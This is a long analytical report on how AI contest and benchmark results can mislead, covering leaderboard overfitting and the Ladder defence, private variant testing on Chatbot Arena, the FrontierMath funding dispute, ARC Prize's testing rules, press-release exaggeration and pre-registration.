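| The exact number | 51% | 62% |
| Only "fail" or "pass" | 31% | 77% |

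One extra judge should change a reader's estimate by 11 percentage points, but a reader who hears only the verdict changes theirs by 46, because "pass" covers any count from ten to thirty judges and "fail" any count from zero to nine. The two AI systems that reached the gold cut-off at the 2025 mathematics olympiad also scored exactly the minimum required.

A threshold is useful for deciding whether to pay a prize, but any threshold will separate some nearly equal scores. Organisers can make a pass or fail result less misleading by publishing the underlying count and its uncertainty interval alongside it.

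### Fitting a system to a leaderboard

The 2012 and 2014 Turing tests were two years apart, but entrants in an online competition may submit hundreds of times and see a score after each submission. They can then "overfit", or adapt a system to the quirks of one set of questions, so that it scores better on those than on new questions of the same kind.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has yes-or-no questions, 4,000 of which determine the public leaderboard. The entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The kept sets are, on average, right slightly more than half the time on those 4,000 questions, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined answers should score about 55% on the leaderboard after 200 random submissions and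 about 61% after 1,000. They would still score about 50% on new questions, because the entrant has learned only about the leaderboard's answers.

In general, the error this attack creates grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions. Rounding the displayed scores helps only if it is coarse. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places at the time, far too fine to stop an attack on a test of this size.

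Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what an entrant can learn from each try:

1. The organiser's software stores the entrant's best score so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, the software compares its score with that best.
3. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the software displays it, rounded, and stores it as the new best.
4. If not, the software displays the old best again.

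An entrant who submits random answers therefore sees no change when one set happens to do slightly better than the last, and can't tell which submissions to keep. In the simplest version the organiser picks the margin. In another, the software calculates it as *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions and *s* measures how much the difference between the two submissions' errors varies from question to question. If two submissions disagree on a tenth of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, the margin is about half a percentage point.

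Blum and Hardt proved that, with *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error of the Ladder's best displayed score grows at most in proportion to the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. Because this bound depends on *k* only through its logarithm, a thousandfold increase in submissions raises it only slightly. They also reran a Kaggle competition on judging photographs, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method, so honest entrants would have lost very little if it had been used.

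The protection weakens if one person opens many accounts, because each account gets its own ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Why Kaggle entrants rarely overfit

The attack works on paper and in simulation, but people seem to do little damage of this kind in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits its test questions into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winners. If entrants had fitted their systems to the public part, their scores should have dropped on the private part.

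In the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the difference between public and private scores was typically small and about as often positive as negative. The differences were a little worse among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting would matter most. In one large competition, the public scores of these submissions were about one percentage point too high. The gaps were often larger than chance alone would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was too small to change the conclusions about which entries were best.

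Five competitions had much larger gaps, and all had an obvious defect. Four had test sets that were very small, or small in effect. One of these had only 90 public questions, and another drew about 4,000 recordings from seven people. In the fifth, the organisers had not divided the questions at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test questions as a reasonable minimum, though they want broader evidence before recommending it generally.

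Several features of these competitions explain why the results differed from the theory. The test sets were large, and the error the attack produces shrinks as the number of questions grows. Private questions decided the winners, so entrants gained nothing by fitting the public ones. Most entrants were also trying to improve their systems rather than extract answers. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last behaves as if the Ladder were already in place. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that similar systems also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tries.

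A more recent study supports the same conclusion. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models on five image and language tasks. They chose each model's settings in two ways, with separate validation data and with the test set itself, which textbooks forbid. Choosing on the test set raised scores on every task, but the gain was usually smaller than the variation from other sources of noise. When every model was tuned on the test set, the rankings hardly changed. But each choice was among only 30 configurations, and a determined entrant might try far more.

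These findings are more reassuring for a contest that rewards first place than for one with a fixed threshold. If every score is one point too high, the order stays the same, but a system that should have fallen just below the threshold passes. On a test with 120 tasks, one point is about one task. Fregonara and colleagues recount a larger effect of the same kind on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. When other researchers built a new test set in the same way as the old one, accuracy fell by 11–14%, mostly because the new pictures differed slightly. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but a model that passed an 80% threshold on the old test might have failed it on the new one.

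Many headline claims come from contests that lack Kaggle's protections. These contests have six problems or thirty judges instead of thousands of questions, and entrants often choose which result to announce.

### The best of many private tries

An entrant that tests several versions and publishes only the best can get a higher score through luck, even if it learns nothing about the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings.

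Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site's main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

They also submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

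A company gains more from many private tries when its variants' scores are more widely spread. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5σ above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9σ and the best of 50 about 2.2σ. From their simulation, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary of the findings, but about 50 points for 20 in the main text. Under the bell-curve assumption, the first estimate implies a σ of about 65 points and the second about 27, so they can't both describe the same spread.

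In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the larger figure because the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and did not come from Arena data. In its own analysis, it found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank towards zero as new visitors voted. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so chance could explain the difference in their scores.

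LMArena's 11 points are plausible if the variants are equally good. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants should be overrated by roughly 14 points. But variants usually differ in ability, and The Decoder reports that the study's researchers called it unrealistic to assume otherwise. LMArena replied that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

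LMArena is right that a real difference in quality isn't statistical bias, provided the company releases the model that earned the score. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it does. Fresh votes do remove the luck, as LMArena says, but companies announce their scores at launch, when few fresh votes exist. The overlap between the identical copies' intervals is a weak defence, because a company that can pick the luckier copy exploits that uncertainty. The 100-point estimate is probably much too high as a measure of luck alone. Schema's second tries on ARC-AGI-3 benefited from the same effect, but its makers disclosed them.

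Several of the researchers behind the study worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit several. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after the release. Those votes would correct the score fairly quickly, but launch-day headlines might leave out the label.

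### More runs or more problems

Organisers can reduce luck by running a system several times. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this helps. They gave 16 language models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. The variance of a model's average score is

(σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N,

where *N* is the number of problems, *R* the number of runs per problem, σ_b² the variation in difficulty between problems for that model, and μ_w the variation between runs on the same problem. More runs shrink only the second term, while more problems shrink both.

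On these problems the second term was already small, because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues also warn against counting 99 problems with five runs each as 495 independent results, because doing so made the intervals about half as wide as they should be. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to tell apart. The tests used a setting that makes models' answers fairly consistent, so repetition could help more where answers vary more.

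Whether to repeat a test also depends on the claim. Repeated runs are what is needed to show that a model can reliably solve this year's olympiad paper, because the choice of problems adds no uncertainty to that claim. For a claim that the model can solve olympiad problems in general, the sample is still only six problems, however many times the model attempts them. New problems are also expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues' formula implies that about five runs per problem give the most precision for the money if a new problem costs as much as 100 model answers.

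Judges also add noise, including AI judges like those that marked the coding company Cline's unofficial olympiad test. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that AI judges changed their verdict 13.6% of the time on average when asked again. At that rate, about 14 outcomes on a 100-question test would change between one marking and the next. Some changes would cancel out, but the total would still typically move by almost four points. The paper proposes judging everything five to ten times, then giving the doubtful cases 20 to 50 trials.

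### How many judges, problems or games are enough

The size a test needs depends on how far the system's true ability lies from the threshold. Suppose an organiser wants to show that a program fools more than 30% of judges and expects its true rate to be 40%. The organiser accepts a 5% risk of passing a program whose true rate is only 30%, and wants at least an 80% chance of passing one at 40%. An approximate formula is

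n ≈ [(1.645·√(0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84·√(0.4 × 0.6))/(0.4 − 0.3)]² ≈ 136,

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to those two risks. Because judges come in whole numbers, the organiser needs slightly more. With 150 judges and a rule that at least 55 must be fooled, a program at 30% passes just under 5% of the time and one at 40% about 82% of the time. A program at 25%, which had a one-in-five chance in London, would pass about once in 1,000 attempts.

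The London event divided its 150 tests among five programs. Having several entrants also creates more chances of a lucky pass, which the organiser has to allow for. Five programs with a true rate of 30%, each facing 150 judges, would produce at least one pass about 21% of the time. Reducing the risk for each program to 1% keeps the overall risk below 5%, but requires about 230 judges per program.

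The second example is a perfect score. In 2026, Xiaohongshu's model solved all six olympiad problems. If we treat these as a random sample of such problems, a model that solves a share *p* of them gets six out of six with probability *p*^6. This falls to 5% at *p* = 0.61, so the result supports the claim that the model solves more than about 61% of problems like these. The five out of six that OpenAI and Google reported in 2025 supports only about 42%. To claim more than 90% at the same level of confidence, a model needs a perfect record on *n* problems, where

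0.9^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 29,

or about five olympiad papers without a mistake. This is a demanding test even for an excellent model. One that truly solves 99% of problems would still slip up at least once in 29 about a quarter of the time, so an organiser might prefer a longer test that allows a few failures.

Comparing closely matched programs takes even larger samples. If one program wins 55% of its decisive games against another, an organiser needs about 640 such games to show that it is the stronger player, with the same risks as in the first example. Each pair of models in Game Arena's chess tournament played 40 games. Even if none were drawn, the stronger model would have to win about 70% of the time for the organiser to have an 80% chance of showing that it is stronger.

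## Documents and press coverage: who pays, who announces and what gets reported

A lucky or hand-picked score misleads the public only if somebody announces it and others repeat it. Contracts, testing policies, press releases and news stories show who could have announced or repeated it. The best measurements of how claims become stronger on their way to the public come from health research, where researchers can compare each announcement with the journal article behind it.

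### Press releases and the news that follows them

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles they described and 668 related news stories. The study counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article by giving more direct advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, or applying a finding from animals or cells to people. It rated causal claims on a seven-step scale, on which "linked to cancer risk" is weaker than "might increase", which is weaker than "increases".

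Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study under the same title with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Type of exaggeration | Year of releases | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
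| Cause from correlation | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The two studies agree closely on causal claims and animal research. Journalists mostly repeated exaggerations already in the press release. The 2011 figures imply that about 70% of the news stories with exaggerated causal claims, and about 85% of those that exaggerated animal research, followed a release with the same exaggeration. Scientists share responsibility with press officers, because universities seldom issue a release without the scientists' approval.

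The result for advice did not hold up. Bratton and colleagues suspect the problem is their definition of exaggeration, which covers cases such as a press officer who adds a sensible warning against eating too much chocolate.

Exaggeration seems to have brought the universities little extra coverage. In 2011, 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. But exaggerated releases got more coverage in all six comparisons in the two studies, so there may be a small real effect. Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study of 129 releases, in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.04).

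These studies are observational, so they can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news. A journalist who never saw the release might have drawn the same conclusion from the journal article. The exaggerated releases may also have described less newsworthy research, in which case the figures understate how much exaggeration increased coverage. The journal article is an imperfect baseline because it may also contain exaggeration.

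Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) later found broadly similar results for press releases from scientific journals in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found fewer overstated causal claims after the 2014 study than before it. Press offices can evidently change their habits, but a before-and-after comparison doesn't show that the 2014 study caused the change.

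None of these studies covers AI contests, so their percentages may not apply there. Contest results are often announced without a journal article, which leaves reporters with less to check. For example, the University of Reading announced in 2014 that a program had passed the Turing test, a year before the organisers published the judges' individual verdicts. Researchers could use the same method on contests by comparing each announcement with the score sheets.

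Headlines about AI can also leave out qualifications that the articles include. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, went on to call the test "the benchmark designed to measure real intelligence". The article notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was statistically level with two other models and improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that these results did not rule out a broader gain in reasoning, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole.

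### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems under confidentiality agreements. The best models of the time solved about 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2%, and The Decoder reproduces OpenAI's marketing chart comparing this score with the previous record. Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper that day, after four versions that did not mention OpenAI.

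In January 2025 one of Epoch AI's contractors complained about this on the forum LessWrong, in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many contributors had not known who was paying for their work, and the contractor thought most had expected only Epoch AI to use the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, whom Fortune (2025) identifies as Epoch AI's associate director, replied: "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." Besiroglu explained that the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming its funder until around o3's launch, and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

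Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing as a held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had asked to name OpenAI before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. Epoch AI also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

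Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore run the test privately, choose when to announce a score, and decide when the public learned who had paid for the questions.

Epoch AI's early explanations caused further confusion. Besiroglu wrote as if the held-out set already existed, while Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch AI was still developing it and had not yet verified the 25%. Without the held-out set, Epoch AI could not test o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. The economist Paul Romer called these messages "muddled" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

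### Did access raise o3's score?

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained models on the problems. Besiroglu said that the company had agreed verbally not to, and Glazer personally believed that the score was genuine. One contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check.

Other critics argued that a company can benefit without training on the problems. If it tests many small or half-trained models on them, it learns which changes to its methods help, and later models improve on that benchmark in particular. This is the same danger as fitting a system to a leaderboard, but it is greater than in most Kaggle contests because FrontierMath had only a few hundred questions.

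In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of o3, which did worse than OpenAI had originally stated (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). This doesn't settle the matter either, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December.

People would probably have read too much into o3's 25% score on FrontierMath even if OpenAI had paid nothing. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recalls that Glazer, on seeing the score, expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's author had been alarmed too. A few weeks later, o3-mini, a smaller model that scored 20% on the same benchmark, was released to the public, and the author concluded that "we over-updated".

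### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states next to the results that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In July 2026, Epoch AI launched a successor, a set of unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI alone owns the new set, unlike the earlier benchmark, and sells access to its verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions, to anyone. At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer.

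So OpenAI could still check its own attempts in private before anyone else. But the arrangement was public from the start, and rivals could buy the same access. Private attempts also matter less when the problems are unsolved, because a correct solution is a discovery no matter how many attempts came before it.

FrontierMath's secrecy also kept most people outside the project from finding its errors earlier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. The errors probably lowered scores more often than they raised them, since a model that solves a problem correctly loses the point if the answer key is wrong.

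### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

FrontierMath's funder had so much access that outsiders could not fully trust its score. In June 2026, the organiser of another test could not produce a score because it lacked sufficient access.

ARC Prize requires "zero data retention" from every company whose models it tests, so the company may not store the secret tasks it receives. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June under a policy of keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter The Batch, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would publish results if it could test the model without giving up the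 questions.

Each side had a reasonable motive, but together their rules left the public without a verified score. ARC Prize controls the semi-private tasks, so nobody else could run them. Anthropic could still test the model on ARC Prize's public tasks and announce the result. When a company's terms keep organisers from running their secret tests on its model, the company's own figures can easily become the only ones available.

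For Fable 5 as a whole, The Batch reports independent scores from several evaluators, including Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, but they were hard to interpret because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some questions or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% (second place) when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% (94th place) when Vals AI counted them as failures.

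The missing score also affected how impressive the next model looked. The Decoder described Opus 5's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July as nearly four times the previous record, GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The same article reports that, according to ARC Prize, Anthropic's "Fable-class" models score about 20%. If that is right, Opus 5's score was only about one and a half times that of the best earlier model. ARC Prize's results page lists no such score, so it is unclear how the 20% was obtained.

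Anthropic changed its data retention rule within three months. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to complaints from business customers, some of whom could not legally let Anthropic store their data. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 business customers. It announced a system that would keep the monitoring data in storage the customer controls, and it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until that system was ready.

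ARC Prize's results page now lists Fable 5 scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but not the date they were added. It still has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2, from November, is the first Fable model with a score on all three tests.

### Six contests compared

The contests in the table differ in who paid, who judged and who announced the results. They are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how often organisers or entrants hide failures.

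| Contest | Organiser | Who paid | Who announced the best-known claim | Who judged | Did failures become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner Prize, 1991 | Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies | Hugh Loebner (the prize) | An entrant, in an advertisement | Ten members of the public | Yes, in a referee's report |
| Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997 | IBM | IBM | IBM, after public games | The rules of chess | Yes, including Deep Blue's 1996 defeat |
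| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2004 | DARPA | DARPA | DARPA | Officials, by distance and time | Yes, no vehicle finished |
| Winograd Schema Challenge, 2016 | Researchers in common-sense reasoning | Nuance | The organisers | An answer key | Yes, the best score was 58% |
| AI results at the olympiad, 2025 | The IMO, without formal rules for AI | The AI companies | OpenAI, then Google | Former medallists for OpenAI, IMO coordinators for Google | Only if a company chose to publish them |
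| ARC Prize, 2025 | ARC Prize | Donors, including AI companies | ARC Prize | Software, on secret tasks | Yes, the best score was 24%, far below the 85% threshold |

The source of the money only partly explains the differences in this table. Failures come out when someone other than the entrant knows about the attempt before there is a result. IBM organised, paid for and entered the chess match, which is as clear a conflict of interest as any in the table, but it could not have hidden a defeat because the games took place in public. At the 2025 olympiad an outside body set the problems, but a company with a poor score could have said nothing. So could the companies that tested private variants on Chatbot Arena.

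People can still exaggerate their success when failures are published, as Joseph Weintraub's advertisement for his Loebner Prize program shows. Companies also sometimes disclose failures they could have hidden. OpenAI and Google both admitted that their models had failed to solve one olympiad problem, though the models still scored enough points for gold.

ARC Prize has the most complicated finances of the six organisers, because it accepts donations from companies whose models it tests. When it announced the first five AI laboratories to sponsor it, ARC Prize said that companies like to publicise their scores for reasons that include product launches and start-up fundraising. It has safeguards that FrontierMath lacked at first. It names its donors, gives them no access to the hidden tasks, and bars staff and board members with an interest in a company from decisions about testing it. Its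 refusal to test Fable 5 is modest evidence that it follows its rules even when this means giving up a popular result.

One of ARC Prize's criteria favours large companies. A commercial model normally qualifies for the verified leaderboard only if its provider earns more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with many paying customers has less to gain from building a model that is good only at ARC's puzzles. That is plausible, but the criterion means a small company with an equally good model will usually have to announce its own score.

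### Publicity without a pass

Organisers can fairly reply that publicity helps them raise money and doesn't depend on anyone passing. Good tests are expensive to write, and few donors would pay for one that nobody has heard of. A commenter on the LessWrong post used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

ARC Prize's record supports this reply. Nobody won its grand prize in 2024, but the number of teams rose slightly the next year, from 1,430 to 1,455. It also received 90 research papers, up from 47, and all four major American AI laboratories reported results on its tests when they released models. DARPA also attracted far more applicants after a race that no vehicle finished.

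Many organisers also publicise low scores. ARC Prize analysed unsuccessful games by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. Poor results can also make headlines in major journals. In June 2026 the best AI model solved six of the ten new problems in First Proof, a test of research mathematics. Castelvecchi (2026) reported this in *Nature* under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*.

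These examples count against the claim that organisers need an entrant to pass to get attention, but most involve organisers who had said in advance that their tests would be hard. A failure then confirms what they said and does them no harm. It can hurt an entrant with something to sell, or an organiser who has promised the public a historic event. News of a failure can also be as selective as news of a success. Six correct solutions out of ten could instead have supported a headline about how much research mathematics AI can now do.

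Press releases can also get coverage without exaggerating. The British studies found no clear evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, and in the 2011 sample, 69% of releases that qualified their causal claims reached the news, compared with 51% of those that did not. Few releases included such caveats, so the difference could be chance, and universities may have added caveats mainly to stories they already expected to be popular. Still, contest organisers have little evidence that reporting the number of judges or the harness would reduce their coverage.

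## Verification and pre-registration: existing rules, evidence and a worked protocol

Organisers probably lose little coverage by reporting the number of judges or the harness, so they can be more careful. They can arrange verification, pre-registration or both, but these help only if people know what each check covers.

### Four questions for a checker

1. Is the output correct?
2. Were the conditions as stated?
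3. Can the entrant get the result again?
4. Does the headline follow from the result?

A computer-checked proof settles only the first question. Proof-checking software confirmed every step of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the one the Clay Institute wrote. The check can't show how much help people gave or how many similar problems the agents failed to solve, and both matter in judging what the model can do.

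The same result often gets different answers to the four questions. At the 2025 mathematics olympiad, the IMO's president confirmed Google's marks but said in the same week that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods. ARC Prize itself ran GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle games, which answers the first two questions well. It ran each setting only once, so the answer to the third depends on the similar scores at neighbouring settings. A headline that compares Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% fails the fourth question, because the two models used different harnesses.

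### ARC Prize's testing policy

ARC Prize has published unusually detailed rules for testing commercial models. Board members and staff may not take part in decisions about companies in which they have an interest, including shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs. Donors have no say over what ARC Prize tests or how.

In November 2025, ARC Prize announced a panel of four academics to "audit and validate" its testing. The current policy names three members and describes their work as a high-level review of methods that doesn't cover individual results. Such a review can catch flaws in the testing rules, though it would probably miss errors in a particular run.

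ARC Prize labels the harness, publishes the settings and gives models no web search or code tools unless it states otherwise. It also posts replays of the ARC-AGI-3 games. If it leaves out a reasoning level, it has to explain why. It did so in June 2026, reporting that Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort had timed out on ARC-AGI-2.

Repeatability is the weakest part of verification. ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average of several, so when scores are close, outsiders cannot tell whether the higher one reflects a better model or chance.

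Outside developers can ask ARC Prize to verify an open-source system. ARC Prize then audits the code, runs it on the semi-private tasks and compares the score with the one on public tasks. It accepts the semi-private score if the two differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. A large gap suggests that the developer fitted the system to the public tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found eight systems with both kinds of score on ARC-AGI-1, and all eight scored 5 to 38 points lower on the semi-private tasks.

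The permitted gap between public and hidden scores can fail an honest system on ARC-AGI-2 and is too loose for weak systems on ARC-AGI-3. Suppose a system solves 75% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks and each set is a random sample of 120. The two scores would differ by more than 3 points about 60% of the time by chance, though careful matching of the sets should reduce this. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.11% on the public tasks and a verified 72.9% on the semi-private ones. That 3.2-point gap would narrowly fail the current rule, but it is not a sign of cheating. On ARC-AGI-3, a system that scored 14% on the public games and nothing on the hidden ones would still be within the limit.

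ARC Prize's documents also conflict on which ARC-AGI-3 games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3*, the March 2026 technical report, describes the public games as "materially easier" than the private ones. ARC Prize repeated this in June to explain why Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the others. The current policy describes the public games as harder. This may be because human and machine difficulty differ, or because ARC Prize learned something from later tests. A checker needs to know what score gap to expect before treating one as suspicious.

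The 30-day publication rule stops a donor from hiding a released model's bad score. It is weaker for unreleased models, because ARC Prize doesn't have to publish a model's score until 30 days after its release. A company that had three versions tested and released one would leave two scores unpublished, which is the problem Singh and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena. ARC Prize tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool, which should limit this, but a public count of tests per company would be a stronger safeguard.

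ARC Prize can remove a manipulated result, announce the removal, and permanently ban whoever manipulated it. This is a real penalty for a company that wants to quote its next score at a launch.

### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize limits each run to $10,000 to keep companies from overwhelming the test with computing power, according to a summary of an interview with co-founder Mike Knoop (TBPN Digest, 2026). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* likewise states that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

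Organisers can report an expensive run without breaking a rule that limits spending. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* first gave o3's score within the limit, then separately reported the higher score from a far more expensive run. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 went over the limit on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize promised a hard maximum for each game.

Three months later, GPT-6 Astra's runs at medium effort and above also went over the limit, according to figures from ARC Prize. A $10,000 limit allows about $182 a game over 55 games, and the most expensive run averaged $874 a game. No exception in the policy covers these runs. Either the limit no longer applies to commercial models on ARC-AGI-3 or ARC Prize waived it, and a reader of the policy can't tell which. The most likely reason is practical, since the technical report had already put the cost of a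 full test at tens of thousands of dollars and limited agents to five times the human action count on each level.

ARC Prize printed the costs next to the scores. But if it had stopped each run at $10,000, Astra would have left games unfinished and scored lower. An organiser who enforces a limit on one entrant and waives it for another can decide who passes, even without meaning to. ARC Prize should either raise the limit or list the exceptions.

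### Offline reruns on Kaggle

Kaggle controls the test conditions by running entrants' code itself, offline and on hidden games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* presents its official score from this process, 16.53, separately from the scores that other developers reported for themselves on public games with unlimited time.

Under these rules, nobody has to rely on entrants' own accounts of their tools, time or human help. Winners publish their code, so others can repeat the result. The method can also handle very large numbers of entries. Faisal reports 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams across the two ARC competitions in 2026. However, the method can't be used on models that companies refuse to hand over, which include most of the models in the news.

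In guidance for organisers, Reuel and colleagues ask test developers to publish a plan before they build a test. The plan should state the ability they want to measure, the claims they intend to make and the criteria for choosing or dropping tasks. Such a plan would have shown whether a critic was right to accuse ARC Prize of p-hacking its human baseline.

### What pre-registration changed in medicine and psychology

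Nobody has measured how pre-registration affects AI contests, so the evidence has to come from other fields. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

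Registration required researchers to name their main outcome before they saw the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, they found a significant benefit on another outcome related to heart disease. Without registration, researchers could have presented many of those benefits as the main result. An AI company that tests a model on several benchmarks, at several effort levels, has a similar choice of which result to present as the main one.

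Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Every unregistered trial is also an old trial, so their data can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes over time. They think placebo use and industry support are unlikely explanations, because researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods, and nearly all the later trials had industry support, which should have favoured good results. They find it more plausible that the drop came from improvements in ordinary care, which make a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, or from the institute's closer involvement in designing the trials.

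Their tables suggest another possible explanation for the drop. Sixteen of the 30 earlier trials, but only four of the later ones, had a main outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which is easier to change than the number of deaths or heart attacks. Among the remaining trials, 7 of the 14 earlier ones still found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. The choice of outcome therefore explains at most part of the drop.

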